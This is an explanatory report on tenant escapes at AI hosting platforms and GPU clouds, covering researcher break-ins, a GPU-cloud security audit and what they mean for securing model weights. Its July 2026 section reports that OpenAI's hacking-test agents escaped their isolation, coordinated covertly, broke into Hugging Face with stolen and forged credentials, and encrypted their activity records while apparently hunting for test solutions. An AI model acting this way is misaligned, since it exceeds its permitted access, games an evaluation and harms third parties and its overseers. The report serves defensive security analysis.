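# What tenant escapes on AI platforms imply for hosting sensitive and frontier model weights

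## Hosted models, tenants and weights

An AI platform is a service that stores, trains or runs AI models for its customers. Most companies that build on AI do not own the processors it needs, so they rent time on shared machines. Each customer is a tenant, and the platform's operator promises to keep each tenant out of the others' data and programs. A tenant escape occurs when one tenant gains access to another's data or programs, or to the platform's own systems. Security researchers have demonstrated several tenant escapes on working platforms.

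A tenant may keep a trained model on a platform, and that model can be the company's most valuable asset. What do the known escapes show about the risk of placing a proprietary model, or one of the most capable ("frontier") models, on shared infrastructure? And how far do findings from a few research firms, mostly about smaller platforms, apply to the systems on which the major AI labs serve their own models?

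### What weights are, and why a processor must be able to read them

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts them until the model's output is useful, and the developer then saves them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes the result as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". The files are big. In an example from the *GPU Glossary* by Modal, which rents out AI processors, 500 billion 16-bit weights take up one terabyte.

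A thief who copies those files needs little else. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, lists two other requirements, which are processors to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout of the calculations that use the weights). The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. At the time of the report, running the model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while training had reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief's copy also runs without the owner's restrictions and monitoring.

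Encryption protects the weights well enough while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network, but not while the model is answering a question. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the processor multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by the weights. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) notes that this means loading the entire set of parameters from memory for every token. Some designs use only part of the weights for each token, but the part changes, so all of them stay loaded. In Modal's example, a processor that reads ten terabytes a second needs a tenth of a second to read the weights once, which limits it to about ten tokens a second. Reading the weights from a disk each time would be far too slow, so they stay unencrypted in the memory of the GPU, the type of processor that does most AI work, for as long as the model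 is running. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI lab Anthropic, says that running a model requires full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights.

Model weights are harder to keep offline than other valuable secrets, because a model earns nothing if nobody can reach it. OpenAI compares weights with the master keys behind website certificates and with cryptocurrency savings, both of which their owners can keep permanently offline.

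Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, but it does not yet help protect model weights. It is very slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) needed 25.3 seconds on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs just to take in a 128-token prompt, with a model of only 8 billion weights. Current systems also tend to encrypt the user's prompt rather than the weights. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, "the server holds the model weights in plaintext". Confidential computing, a set of processor features that encrypt data in use, reduces the number of people and programs able to read the weights, but the chip doing the arithmetic still needs them unencrypted.

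### Two companies on one platform

Alder and Birch are two invented companies that sign up with the same AI platform. Alder has spent a year adapting a model to read hospital scans. Birch, a start-up unknown to Alder, wants to run a customer-service chatbot. What separates the two companies on the platform depends on how it assigns their workloads to machines.

The cheapest way to separate tenants is to give each company a container, which packages a program with the files it needs but shares the operating system's kernel with every other program on the machine. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, disks and devices. If Alder's and Birch's containers run on one server, a flaw in the shared kernel, or in the software that sets up containers, may let Birch's program escape onto the server itself. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating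 system and kernel, separated from its neighbors by a layer of software called the hypervisor. *Multi-tenancy*, a guide from Kubernetes, the project whose software most container platforms use, rates containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines. Alder could also rent bare metal, which is a whole physical server. No other tenant's programs would then run beside Alder's, but the platform would still manage the server from outside and give it to another tenant when Alder leaves.

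Kubernetes automates the placing of workloads, which is impractical to do by hand across thousands of servers. It joins servers, called nodes, into a cluster, where a control plane creates, places and manages everything that runs. When Alder asks for two copies of its scan reader, the control plane picks the nodes, starts the containers and gives them the passwords they need. The control plane therefore has power over every workload in the cluster, including Birch's. Tenants share the control plane and, according to Google Cloud's *Multitenancy overview*, they also share the cluster's add-ons and controllers.

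That sharing determines how far an escape can go. *Tenant Isolation*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns that an attacker who gains access to one host in a cluster can retrieve all the secrets and storage volumes mounted on it, then impersonate the node's management agent to move further. It also says that only the cluster provides a strong security boundary. Alder could pay for dedicated nodes, so that someone who broke out of a container elsewhere would land on a node without Alder's files. But according to the Kubernetes documentation, all tenants would still share the management services, and a skilled attacker could use those services' permissions to move between nodes.

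Separate clusters for every tenant would be safer, but platforms hesitate because, as AWS explains, each cluster needs its own control plane and cannot use another's spare capacity. Platforms that host AI models have an even stronger reason to share. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* that most models on these platforms receive requests rarely, or in bursts with long gaps between. A GPU reserved for each model would sit idle most of the day. So the platform loads Alder's model when a scan comes in, unloads it when the work stops, and gives the GPU to Birch.

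### From upload to reply

Alder's weights start in object storage, a cloud's bulk file store. Anyone with the right credential can fetch them, and the platform has to hold one. For a private model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and pay to run them, the credential is an access token. AWS's *Hugging Face Hub model deployment failures* lists a token without access as one reason such a model fails to load.

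The next step varies by platform. SageMaker, Amazon's model-hosting service, copies the files from storage into a directory that the customer's container can read, according to AWS's *Custom Inference Code with Hosting Services*. Hugging Face's *Use a custom Container Image* describes a further copy, which the platform makes when it builds the weights into a new image based on the customer's container image (the template from which it starts containers). Servers download images from a store called a registry. A company that runs its own cluster may instead put the weights on every node in advance or reuse a local download cache, two options described in Hugging Face's *Using pre downloaded model weights*.

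The serving program then reads the weights from disk into the server's main memory and copies them to the GPU. The copy in main memory can remain after the transfer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in a test with a 16-gigabyte model, the operating system's file cache kept the weights after the first load, so later starts, each with a fresh process, read them from memory. A hospital's scan arrives only after the weights are loaded. The GPU processes the scan, the server returns a few paragraphs of text, and the weights stay where they are.

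Each place below holds either a copy of the weights or the means to get one.

| Place | What lies there | Who or what can ordinarily read it |
|---|---|---|
| Object storage | The uploaded files | Any account or program with a valid credential |
| Registry or download cache | An image or download containing the weights | Anyone with permission to fetch it |
| Server disk | A working copy on each server | The server's administrators, and a program that has escaped onto the server |
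| Main memory | A copy on its way to the GPU, often kept afterwards | The operating system, the hypervisor and whoever controls them |
| GPU memory | The copy in use | The serving program and whoever controls it or the server |
| Backups | Older copies | The accounts and staff that run the backup system |
| Secret and key stores | Passwords, access tokens, decryption keys | Programs that receive them, and the control plane's administrators |

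Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup may undo everything done to protect the model in use. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists storage, network, data-center and support staff among those whose privileged access could expose weights or keys unless something prevents it. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory without confidential computing in place.

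RAND advises owners to centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. It places this measure at only the second of its five security levels, which range from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states. Serving a popular model makes centralizing harder, because a burst of demand requires more servers and, on most platforms, another copy on each. Kim and colleagues propose a pool of memory that a whole cluster can read in place, mainly to save time. This would reduce the number of copies, but every server could reach the shared one. Beyond serving, RAND expects the weights to need protection during training and research as well.

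### Why a model can be a program

A platform that accepts a stranger's model can end up running the stranger's code. Many developers save models in Python's pickle format, and a pickle file can contain commands that the computer carries out when it opens the file. Models with new designs also need Python files that define how to apply the weights. Developers publish these files with the weights, and the usual loading software runs them if the user has turned on a setting that trusts them. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*, ran security scanners over about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing sites, the best known of which, Hugging Face, held some 2.1 million models. Hosting services also let customers supply code. A model package for SageMaker may include a Python file that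 replaces the standard request handling and a list of extra software that AWS installs before the server starts, and Hugging Face lets customers write the entire server. Researchers at the cloud security firm Wiz wrote that "AI models in practice are actually code" after they uploaded a model of their own to Hugging Face and came within reach of other customers' models.

### Three hosting arrangements, and who can run code in each

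Platforms that run customers' own models, such as SageMaker or Hugging Face's paid hosting, let every tenant run code as part of the service. Birch therefore doesn't need to exploit a flaw to get its program onto the platform's machines. The platform's defense starts with the isolation around Birch's container, which is meant to keep Birch from reaching other customers' weights.

A GPU cloud rents out the machines themselves, as containers, virtual machines or bare metal. The tenant can run any software, often with administrator rights inside the rented machine, and builds its own serving system there. If Alder moved to a GPU cloud, it would decide who can run code alongside its model on its rented machines, but it would still rely on the cloud to separate those machines, their disks and their network from Birch's.

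A lab that serves its own model through a text interface gives its users much less access than a platform gives its tenants. Users send and receive text but supply no model files or containers, and the code on the servers holding the weights comes from the lab and its suppliers. To run a program there, a user would first have to find a flaw that allowed it. The distinction is not absolute, because some labs also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), which RAND counts as part of serving the public.

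The same model can also be hosted in more than one way. Large clouds sell access to models through their own services, such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, in which case the cloud answers the user's request. Labs also rent machines. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* names Microsoft, AWS, Oracle and the GPU cloud CoreWeave among the company's suppliers of computing. OpenAI is therefore a host to its users and a tenant of those suppliers. In 2024, it called for infrastructure designed to eliminate whole classes of flaws that could let an attacker in one tenant's space compromise weights in another's.

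## What escapes on AI platforms have reached

Most of the public evidence about tenant escapes on AI platforms comes from Wiz, apart from tests of GPU clouds in 2026 and research on the largest clouds. Between April 2024 and August 2025, Wiz researchers described breaking into Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP AI Core and DigitalOcean's Paperspace, one of them twice. Each time, they ran their own code as a customer could and reported what they found to the platform's operator. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without anyone's permission.

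Security researchers who reach a shared system usually stop before they open other customers' files. Their reports therefore show what access they gained, but not everything a thief could have done with it. No one has described opening another customer's weights in any of these six cases.

| Case | What the intruder did | What the access probably allowed | Another customer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
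| Hugging Face, published April 2024 | Listed a cluster's workloads, read secrets attached to its own, and found it could fetch and overwrite images in a shared registry | Reading other customers' models; planting code in their apps | No opening described |
| Replicate, reported to the company January 2024 | Read a request and its result, and changed the result | Reading and altering all customers' requests; querying their private models | No opening described |
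| SAP AI Core, published July 2024 | Gained administrator rights over a cluster and found customers' code and training data | Reading and changing other customers' models and data | No opening described |
| Replicate again, presented August 2025 | Escaped onto a server and found the password to the shared request queue | Reading and altering customers' requests and results | No opening described |
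| DigitalOcean Paperspace, presented August 2025 | Escaped onto a server, found cluster credentials and listed 727 nodes | Reading customers' secrets, source code and models | In reach, but no opening described |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Ran code on 41 production workers, and copied private datasets and four code repositories | Reading other private files, possibly including weights | Hugging Face found no access to any |

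### Credentials and shared images

Wiz's researchers started with Hugging Face's Inference API, which lets visitors try a model on its web page. They uploaded a private model as a pickle file containing their own code. Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels those it considers dangerous, but it still ran them because many of its users depended on the format. The code started in a container on a Kubernetes cluster hosted by AWS. A common insecure default then let the container obtain the identity of the server it ran on.

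With that identity, Wiz could list every workload in the cluster. The researchers also read the secrets attached to their own workload and showed that such secrets let them move further through the cluster. They did not describe opening anyone else's model.

In its original post, Wiz wrote that its researchers "could gain" access to other customers' models. In its incident database, Wiz credits them with gaining access to other customers' models, apps and datasets, but also says that an attacker "could have" gained it. The step-by-step account supports the weaker version, that access was possible. That inference is still strong, since Hugging Face used this service to run its customers' models and the researchers had gone well beyond their own container.

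Their second target was Spaces, where customers host small AI apps. The container that ran the finished app was well isolated, but code that ran earlier, while the platform built the app's image from the customer's instructions, could reach an internal registry that also served other customers. The registry did not limit each customer to its own images, so an attacker could have fetched another customer's image, along with any weights packed inside it, or replaced it with an altered one. Wiz was mostly concerned about replacement, because the altered image would run as the victim's own app.

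Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the fixes and published its own account of the episode. It also installed Wiz's monitoring and vulnerability scanning. When Wiz published its account, Hugging Face was going through its annual penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. Wiz sells security monitoring, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

About two months later, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to Spaces. The company suspected that the intruder had reached some of the secrets customers stored there, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. These secrets included Hugging Face access tokens, which the company revoked. It also urged customers to switch to tokens with narrower permissions (Dataconomy, 2024). Neither report gives a cause, so the incident cannot be counted as a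 tenant escape, but losing a token that opens private models may matter as much as an escape.

SAP AI Core, where the software company SAP's business customers train and run models, had similar weaknesses. Wiz reported in July 2024 that its researchers had used an ordinary training job to gain administrator rights over the service's cluster. Along the way they found file stores containing customers' code and training data, as well as credentials for SAP's internal image registries. They concluded that an attacker could have read or altered customers' private models and data, and could have used stored cloud credentials to get into customers' accounts elsewhere. SAP fixed the flaws before Wiz published. The evidence of exposure is more direct than at Hugging Face because the researchers saw customers' files, though again they did not describe opening anyone's weights.

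### Prompts and results at Replicate

Replicate lets developers share models, fine-tune them and host private ones, each packaged as a container. Wiz uploaded a container with its own code, and Replicate ran it, as Hugging Face had. Going further was harder this time because, according to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the container lacked the privileges for an easy escape onto the server and had no credentials for the control plane. But it shared its network with another container, which kept an unencrypted connection open to a central queue of customers' requests.

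The researchers used that connection to send commands to the queue. Each entry named a model and contained the user's input and some information about the user. They diverted one entry to their own server, received the input and the model's output, and showed that they could change the output. They planned to use an entry from a second account they owned, so the demonstration may not have involved another user's data.

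Because the queue served many customers, Wiz inferred that an attacker could have read all of their prompts and results and queried their private models. The attacker could not have copied the weights this way, because they never pass through the queue. For many customers, though, having their data read or altered would be worse than losing the weights. If Alder, the invented company with the hospital-scan model, had been a Replicate customer, a stranger could have read its patients' scans or changed the findings.

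Nick Stenning wrote in Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* that the company had deployed a full mitigation within 24 hours. It encrypted all its internal traffic and removed the network privileges that model containers didn't need. Replicate found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and The Hacker News (2024) reported the same when Wiz published its findings that May. This is reassuring about tampering, which would have had to pass through the queue, but less so about eavesdropping, because a program that only listens to unencrypted traffic may leave little trace.

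### One flaw, two platforms

Wiz later reached the same queue by another route. At the Black Hat security conference in 2025, Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho described a flaw (CVE-2024-0132) in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to NVIDIA's GPUs. The toolkit checked that a container was requesting only permitted files, but the result of that check could become outdated before the toolkit acted on it. A specially made container image could exploit that gap to access the whole server's file system.

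A flaw of this kind is about as serious as any that a platform running customers' containers can have. The attacker needs only a container image, which any customer may supply, and many platforms depend on the same toolkit. Ben-Sasson and Riancho described it as one vulnerability affecting the entire cloud ecosystem, and tried it on two companies.

At Replicate, the escape gave them access to the server's files, where they found the password to the central queue. With it, they could again reach and interfere with other customers' prompts and results, for both public and private models.

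The second break almost certainly came after Replicate had repaired the first. The researchers' slides give no date, but they describe the queue as an "old friend", so the researchers had met it before. Wiz reported the first flaw in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it within a day. NVIDIA released its fix, version 1.16.2 of the toolkit, in September 2024. Encrypting the traffic and removing network privileges had closed the original route, but Replicate still ran one queue for many customers and kept the queue's password where someone who had escaped onto a server could find it.

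On DigitalOcean's Paperspace, a service for developing and running models on rented GPUs, the server's file system held credentials for the Kubernetes cluster. The researchers used them to list 727 nodes and then to look up one workload and its registry secret. That workload ran a test image under Riancho's own name, so the secret was probably the researchers' own. Their final diagram shows customers' secrets, source code and models as reachable with the same credentials.

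The credentials could list 727 machines, but the researchers did not say they had entered all of them. The claim about models is also an inference, but it is better supported than the one about Replicate's private models. Credentials that can read registry secrets can be used to download the images those secrets protect, and customers of such a platform often pack their models into images.

NVIDIA, Replicate and DigitalOcean worked with Wiz to fix the problems. Ben-Sasson and Riancho advised platforms to add a barrier based on virtualization rather than rely on containers alone. They ended their talk by announcing another flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266.

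### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, acting on their own over many steps, without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. They were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, but OpenAI let them fetch software packages through a shared internal service. The agents turned this service into a message board and then used it to reach the internet.

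METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents used leaked user credentials to upload datasets that made Hugging Face's processing software run their code, then used credentials they found there to enter other systems.

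In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one production server. They gained an administrator's view of one cluster but could only read its inventory. In another cluster, they started a privileged workload. They collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging. They also downloaded four private code repositories and modified one, but the change never made it into Hugging Face's software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company checked its container images and published packages and found them clean.

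*Customers' data.* Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of Hugging Face's own technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or with CyberGym, another set of hacking exercises. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches of its dataset server. OpenAI's list of what the agents took includes a 16-megabyte private CyberGym archive and a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file, which both fit Hugging Face's description of the datasets. The list also includes ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models, but OpenAI did not say whether that dataset was one of the five.

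*Private models.* Hugging Face stated that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models. It based this finding on about 17,600 actions that it recovered, mostly by decoding records the agents had encrypted, and some activity may be missing.

Private models may also have been closer to exposure than the outcome suggests. The agents downloaded the 731-megabyte file from a user's account with an access token they had forged using signing material taken from Hugging Face's production systems. An attacker who can forge tokens may not need to steal them from customers. OpenAI did not say whether a forged token would have opened private models as well as private datasets, which is the most important open question for an owner of weights.

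The agents also had no particular use for anyone's model. Hugging Face believed that they were trying to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI (2026) took the same view in its first public statement. Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Either way, the agents were looking for material about a test, so their failure to take weights is weak evidence that Hugging Face's defenses would have stopped a thief who wanted them.

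The attack moved faster than the response to it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to network scanning by its agents; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over its package service, and shuts it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents again reach the internet, through a different flaw |
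| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company corrected this figure after publication. By OpenAI's count, the agents went from running code in a single worker to administrator or server-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. Most of the intrusion happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face said afterwards that it had improved its alerts so that a serious signal would reach staff within minutes on any day. OpenAI didn't recognize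 its agents' part in the break-in until nine days after it happened, and by then Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public.

The evidence on what the agents reached comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face themselves, since Wijk and colleagues did not set out to check OpenAI's account. But the companies worked from partly separate records. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked about them, Hugging Face had already replaced two in its own response.

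### From one customer's code to everyone's systems

All these break-ins follow much the same pattern. The platform runs a customer's code or processes a customer's files, and one boundary fails, exposing a credential or a service that many customers share.

A different boundary failed nearly every time. The weak point was a default setting at Hugging Face in 2024, a shared network at Replicate, a flaw in NVIDIA's software at Replicate and DigitalOcean, and a dataset processor at Hugging Face in 2026. No single fix would have prevented all of these failures. Some did not require escaping a container. For example, code that ran while Hugging Face was building an app could already reach the shared registry.

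The shared credentials were passwords or identities that the platform's own software needed, and the shared services trusted anything connecting from inside. OpenAI's research systems had the same weakness. Many test workloads there used a single credential for the package service, and agents used that credential to reach one another and later to gain administrator rights. On July 19, agents also escaped from a container in those systems and became administrators of the cluster. OpenAI said that none of this affected customer data or its products, which run in a separate environment.

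The agents also took over an app that one of Modal's customers had left open to the internet, and gained full control inside that customer's container. But Modal confirmed that its platform and the isolation between its customers had held, so the damage stayed within that customer's account.

Permissions also affected how much an escape exposed. At DigitalOcean, the credentials on one server were enough to list the entire cluster. At Hugging Face in 2026, one agent obtained a server's credentials but could use them to read only that server's record and its own workload. The cluster refused its requests for broader listings and for secrets. Another agent found the credential for the tool Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters, and with it a list of about 54 places to connect to.

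## What tests of 25 GPU clouds found in 2026

The researchers and agents in these cases picked their targets, so the break-ins cannot show how common such weaknesses are. The closest thing to a survey is an audit of GPU clouds by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates them for prospective customers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), published on August 30, reports the results for 32 clusters at 25 providers, which the firm tested between April and July.

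The providers supplied the clusters, and the testers explored them with a customer's access, as Wiz had done elsewhere. They looked for software with publicly known flaws, some more than three years old, and for settings the provider had gotten wrong. They did not look for new flaws and found none. They also interviewed providers and their customers about parts of the design a tenant cannot see. The work began as a check for outdated software and grew into full security audits, which the testers did for free.

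Anyone able to rent a cluster could have done much of this. The testers built their most serious attack in an afternoon. They wrote most of their test code by hand or with openly available models, because the leading commercial models often refused to help.

The testers told every provider what they had found and gave it 90 days to fix the problems. By their account, every provider met the deadline and either confirmed its fix in writing or let the testers check it. When a provider was slow or hostile, the testers took the details to its customers and investors. They did not name most of the providers.

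Most of the faults exposed metadata, meaning the names and activity of other customers' machines rather than the files on them, but a few exposed more than that.

| Shared component | What the testers found | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Management network | Tenants could reach it | Metadata |
| Ordinary network | No separation between tenants | Metadata |
| Storage | Faulty permissions, or a route to the network underneath | Metadata |
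| InfiniBand network | Missing or wrong security keys | Metadata |
| Monitoring system | One key that could read every tenant's records | Metadata and logs |
| Network cards | A path from a rented server to the card's own processor | Possible control of the card; no use of it described |
| Container software | Known flaws that the provider had not repaired | Code execution outside the container |
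| Cluster control plane | Shared servers, old software and open connections | Metadata, credentials and code execution across tenants |

### Other customers' machines in view

A data-center server contains a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. The operator uses it to restart the server or replace its software, even when the server has crashed. These controllers have their own network, which tenants should not be able to reach. The testers found such networks open and learned about other tenants through them. They did not describe taking over a controller, which would have been far worse because a controller has power over the server at a level below any protection the customer installs.

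GPU servers also exchange data over a second, very fast network, often InfiniBand. The operator divides this network among tenants with partition keys, which determine which machines can communicate. NVIDIA, which makes the equipment, says that the hardware enforces these keys and that even an administrator of a compromised server cannot override them. In NVIDIA's design, a central manager assigns the partitions, so tenants cannot choose their own.

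None of this helps if the operator assigns the partitions badly. On one cluster, the provider had created a partition for the testers but left the default partition active. The testers could see 532 machine names and endpoints, including some that belonged to other customers, and went no further. NVIDIA's guidelines recommend one partition per tenant, with only limited membership in the default partition.

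On another cluster, the testers' machines were full members of the default partition. The testers could find 80 machines on the network but could not get a test signal through between their own four. The provider had also left out the key that protects device settings. It said it had rushed to hand over the machines before they were ready for production, so the cluster may have been worse than what its customers normally received. But some of the weaknesses were deliberate, including a single key that the provider confirmed gave it administrator rights on every server in the cluster.

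Seeing a machine's name gives far less access than reading its memory, and the testers did not try to go further. At least one of these findings also seems to predate the 2026 tests. In April 2026, a provider's marketing team asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a published sentence about visible endpoints, because the provider's engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis refused but corrected the test date to November 2025.

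### The key behind the dashboard

One provider gave each customer a dashboard showing how their machines were performing. When the testers first opened theirs, it showed their own four machines and one belonging to another customer. The provider corrected the display. The testers then found that the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements, so only the display kept customers from seeing each other's data.

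The other tenants included banks, telecommunications companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the world's ten largest economies. Their records showed how busy their GPUs were, how much storage each directory used, the names of their projects, and how many requests their models were answering. Some companies were reselling the provider's GPUs, so the testers could sometimes see those companies' customers too. The provider fixed the problem within a week.

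A thief could have learned from these records which tenants were serving models and roughly where each tenant kept its largest files. That information is useful to anyone who also has a way to break in, though no one could have rebuilt a model from the records alone.

### A processor in the network card

Many GPU clouds use network cards that have their own processor, memory and operating system. NVIDIA's version, BlueField, often runs the firewall and enforces the rules that keep tenants' networks apart, so that the server's main processor doesn't have to.

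By default, the card trusts the server's administrator. That makes sense in a company's own data center, but a GPU cloud often makes the tenant the administrator, particularly on bare metal. The tenant may then be able to access the card that confines it. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that closes this path. Nanos and colleagues checked for the path at only a handful of providers and found it on at least one server, but did not describe using it.

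The fault matters most to an owner of weights who has rented bare metal to avoid sharing a server. Suppose Birch, the invented chatbot start-up, rents a server, alters the software on its network card and gives the server back. The provider wipes the server's disks and rents it to Alder. Birch's changes would still be there, because the card keeps its software in its own storage. Even when a tenant has the whole server, changes made by earlier tenants can remain unless the provider also reinstalls the card's software.

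### A year-old flaw, and the virtual machine around it

The audit also found CVE-2025-23266, the second flaw Wiz had announced in NVIDIA's container toolkit. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the toolkit ran a setup program on the server with full administrator rights before a container started. This program accepted settings from the customer's container image, so a malicious image could make it run the attacker's code. The flaw was rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Wiz demonstrated it with a harmless command and inferred that an attacker on a shared server could steal other customers' data and models.

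NVIDIA published its security bulletin in July 2025. SemiAnalysis began testing nine months later and still found providers running vulnerable versions. At several providers, the testers used their image to escape its container and take control of the host operating system.

But that operating system belonged to a virtual machine, not the physical server. The providers had put the virtual machine around the container as a second boundary, and it confined the attack. The testers chose not to attack the virtual machine itself, so they did not find out how well it would have resisted a determined intruder. They list breakouts from virtual machines among their results elsewhere, but do not describe one.

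Other software was out of date too. One low-rated provider failed all four version checks shown for it, and its copy of Docker, a program for running containers, had a flaw that could give a malicious container control of the server. Microsoft's Azure passed the container checks on its Kubernetes service but ran an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum. These checks show only that a known flaw was probably present, which is weaker evidence than a working escape.

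Slow patching explains much of this. Only a handful of the clouds tracked security bulletins automatically. Most of the others updated on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. SemiAnalysis knew of only one, Together, that paid outsiders for reporting security flaws.

### Code on another tenant's machines

The worst case also began with metadata. The provider used vCluster, free software that can give each tenant its own Kubernetes control plane. Those control planes all ran on a single cluster, and the tenants shared its servers. From their own account, the testers could see the names of other tenants' workspaces and details of the physical machines.

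They looked further and found three more problems. All the software on the cluster was at least two years out of date. The network rules that should have blocked traffic between tenants did not work properly. And the management agent on every server, which receives commands from the control plane, was reachable from the public internet.

These faults gave the testers three possible ways to obtain other tenants' credentials and run code in their workloads, and they built one of them. To avoid harming a real customer, they had the provider set up a second account and ran code in it from their first. This showed an actual crossing from one tenant to another, which is stronger evidence than a list of machine names. The repair took several months of reminders and consisted mainly of upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

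One of the real tenants on this cluster was a prominent inference provider, a company that sells access to models by the token. It served openly available models to the public, directly and through the marketplace OpenRouter. According to Nanos and colleagues, any tenant could have exposed the data of the provider's users with a trivial attack. An intruder might also have changed the models' replies. Some programmers let AI agents run any commands a reply contains, so an intruder who changed a reply could have run code on those programmers' computers.

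Users of such a service choose an inference provider, which rents machines from a GPU cloud they may never learn the name of. That cloud's other tenants can affect the security of both the provider and its users. In this case, the models were public, so there was little reason to steal their weights. A private model on the same cluster would probably have been just as exposed, because code running inside a tenant's workload can usually read what the workload reads.

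Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list two later breaches, one in November at the inference provider Fireworks, which affected Uber and the software companies Cursor and Notion, and one at Lightning AI, a platform for developing models. They do not link either breach to a tenant escape in their list, but they argue that GPU clouds and inference providers have become targets.

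### One mistake should never be enough

Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake, such as an unrepaired flaw or a wrong setting, can immediately expose one tenant to another. Providers will always make some mistakes, so a design should keep tenants separated even after one. The monitoring system failed this test because a customer needed only one key to reach everyone's records. Running containers inside virtual machines did keep tenants separated, at least for the flaw that the testers tried.

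It is less clear how much protection is enough. Wiz had advised adding virtualization, but SemiAnalysis considers even virtual machines a bad design if they are the only thing separating tenants on shared hardware. It considers containers alone a more serious flaw.

A provider can also follow the rule without virtual machines. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *CoreWeave*, describe how that company never puts two customers on the same server and resets each server to a clean state before the next customer gets it. Its network cards enforce the boundary between tenants, and it blocks the route from a server to its management controller. A customer who breaks out of a container there reaches only a server it has already rented. Some experienced users complain that the company's restrictions keep them from using ordinary system tools. (Frontier labs generally rent bare metal too, according to SemiAnalysis.)

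The company behind vCluster largely agreed with the audit. Its *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) says that the provider had used a mode called Shared Nodes, even though the documentation recommends Private Nodes for customers who need strong separation. Giving each tenant a separate control plane does not stop someone who escapes from a container on a shared server. SemiAnalysis had told the company about the case before publication, and the company helped the provider redesign its system.

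vCluster also makes a point that limits what layers can do: "No boundary survives misconfiguration." Extra boundaries help most when they fail independently, and here they did not. The same provider had neglected its updates, its network rules and its management agents, and repairing any one of them might still have left another way through. An owner of weights therefore needs to know whether anyone checks the layers, as well as how many there are.

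vCluster has something to sell. It developed Private Nodes partly because CoreWeave had outgrown the shared mode and built its own service, and it now markets the product to other GPU clouds. SemiAnalysis's rating criteria recommend Private Nodes by name, and vCluster advertises this to providers as an advantage in their evaluations.

### Missing figures and commercial interests

SemiAnalysis did not publish how many of the 25 providers had each fault. Its findings refer only to "one provider", "multiple providers" or "at least one" server, so readers cannot work out a failure rate or tell whether a few careless companies account for most of the faults. The audit also does not name the providers with the worst faults, so their customers cannot learn from it that they were exposed.

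The testers also did not describe taking anyone's weights. They reported no attempt to use their first account to copy a model placed in their second, which they could have done without touching a stranger's property. The audit shows that one tenant could run code in another's workload, but not how long copying a large model would have taken or whether the provider would have noticed.

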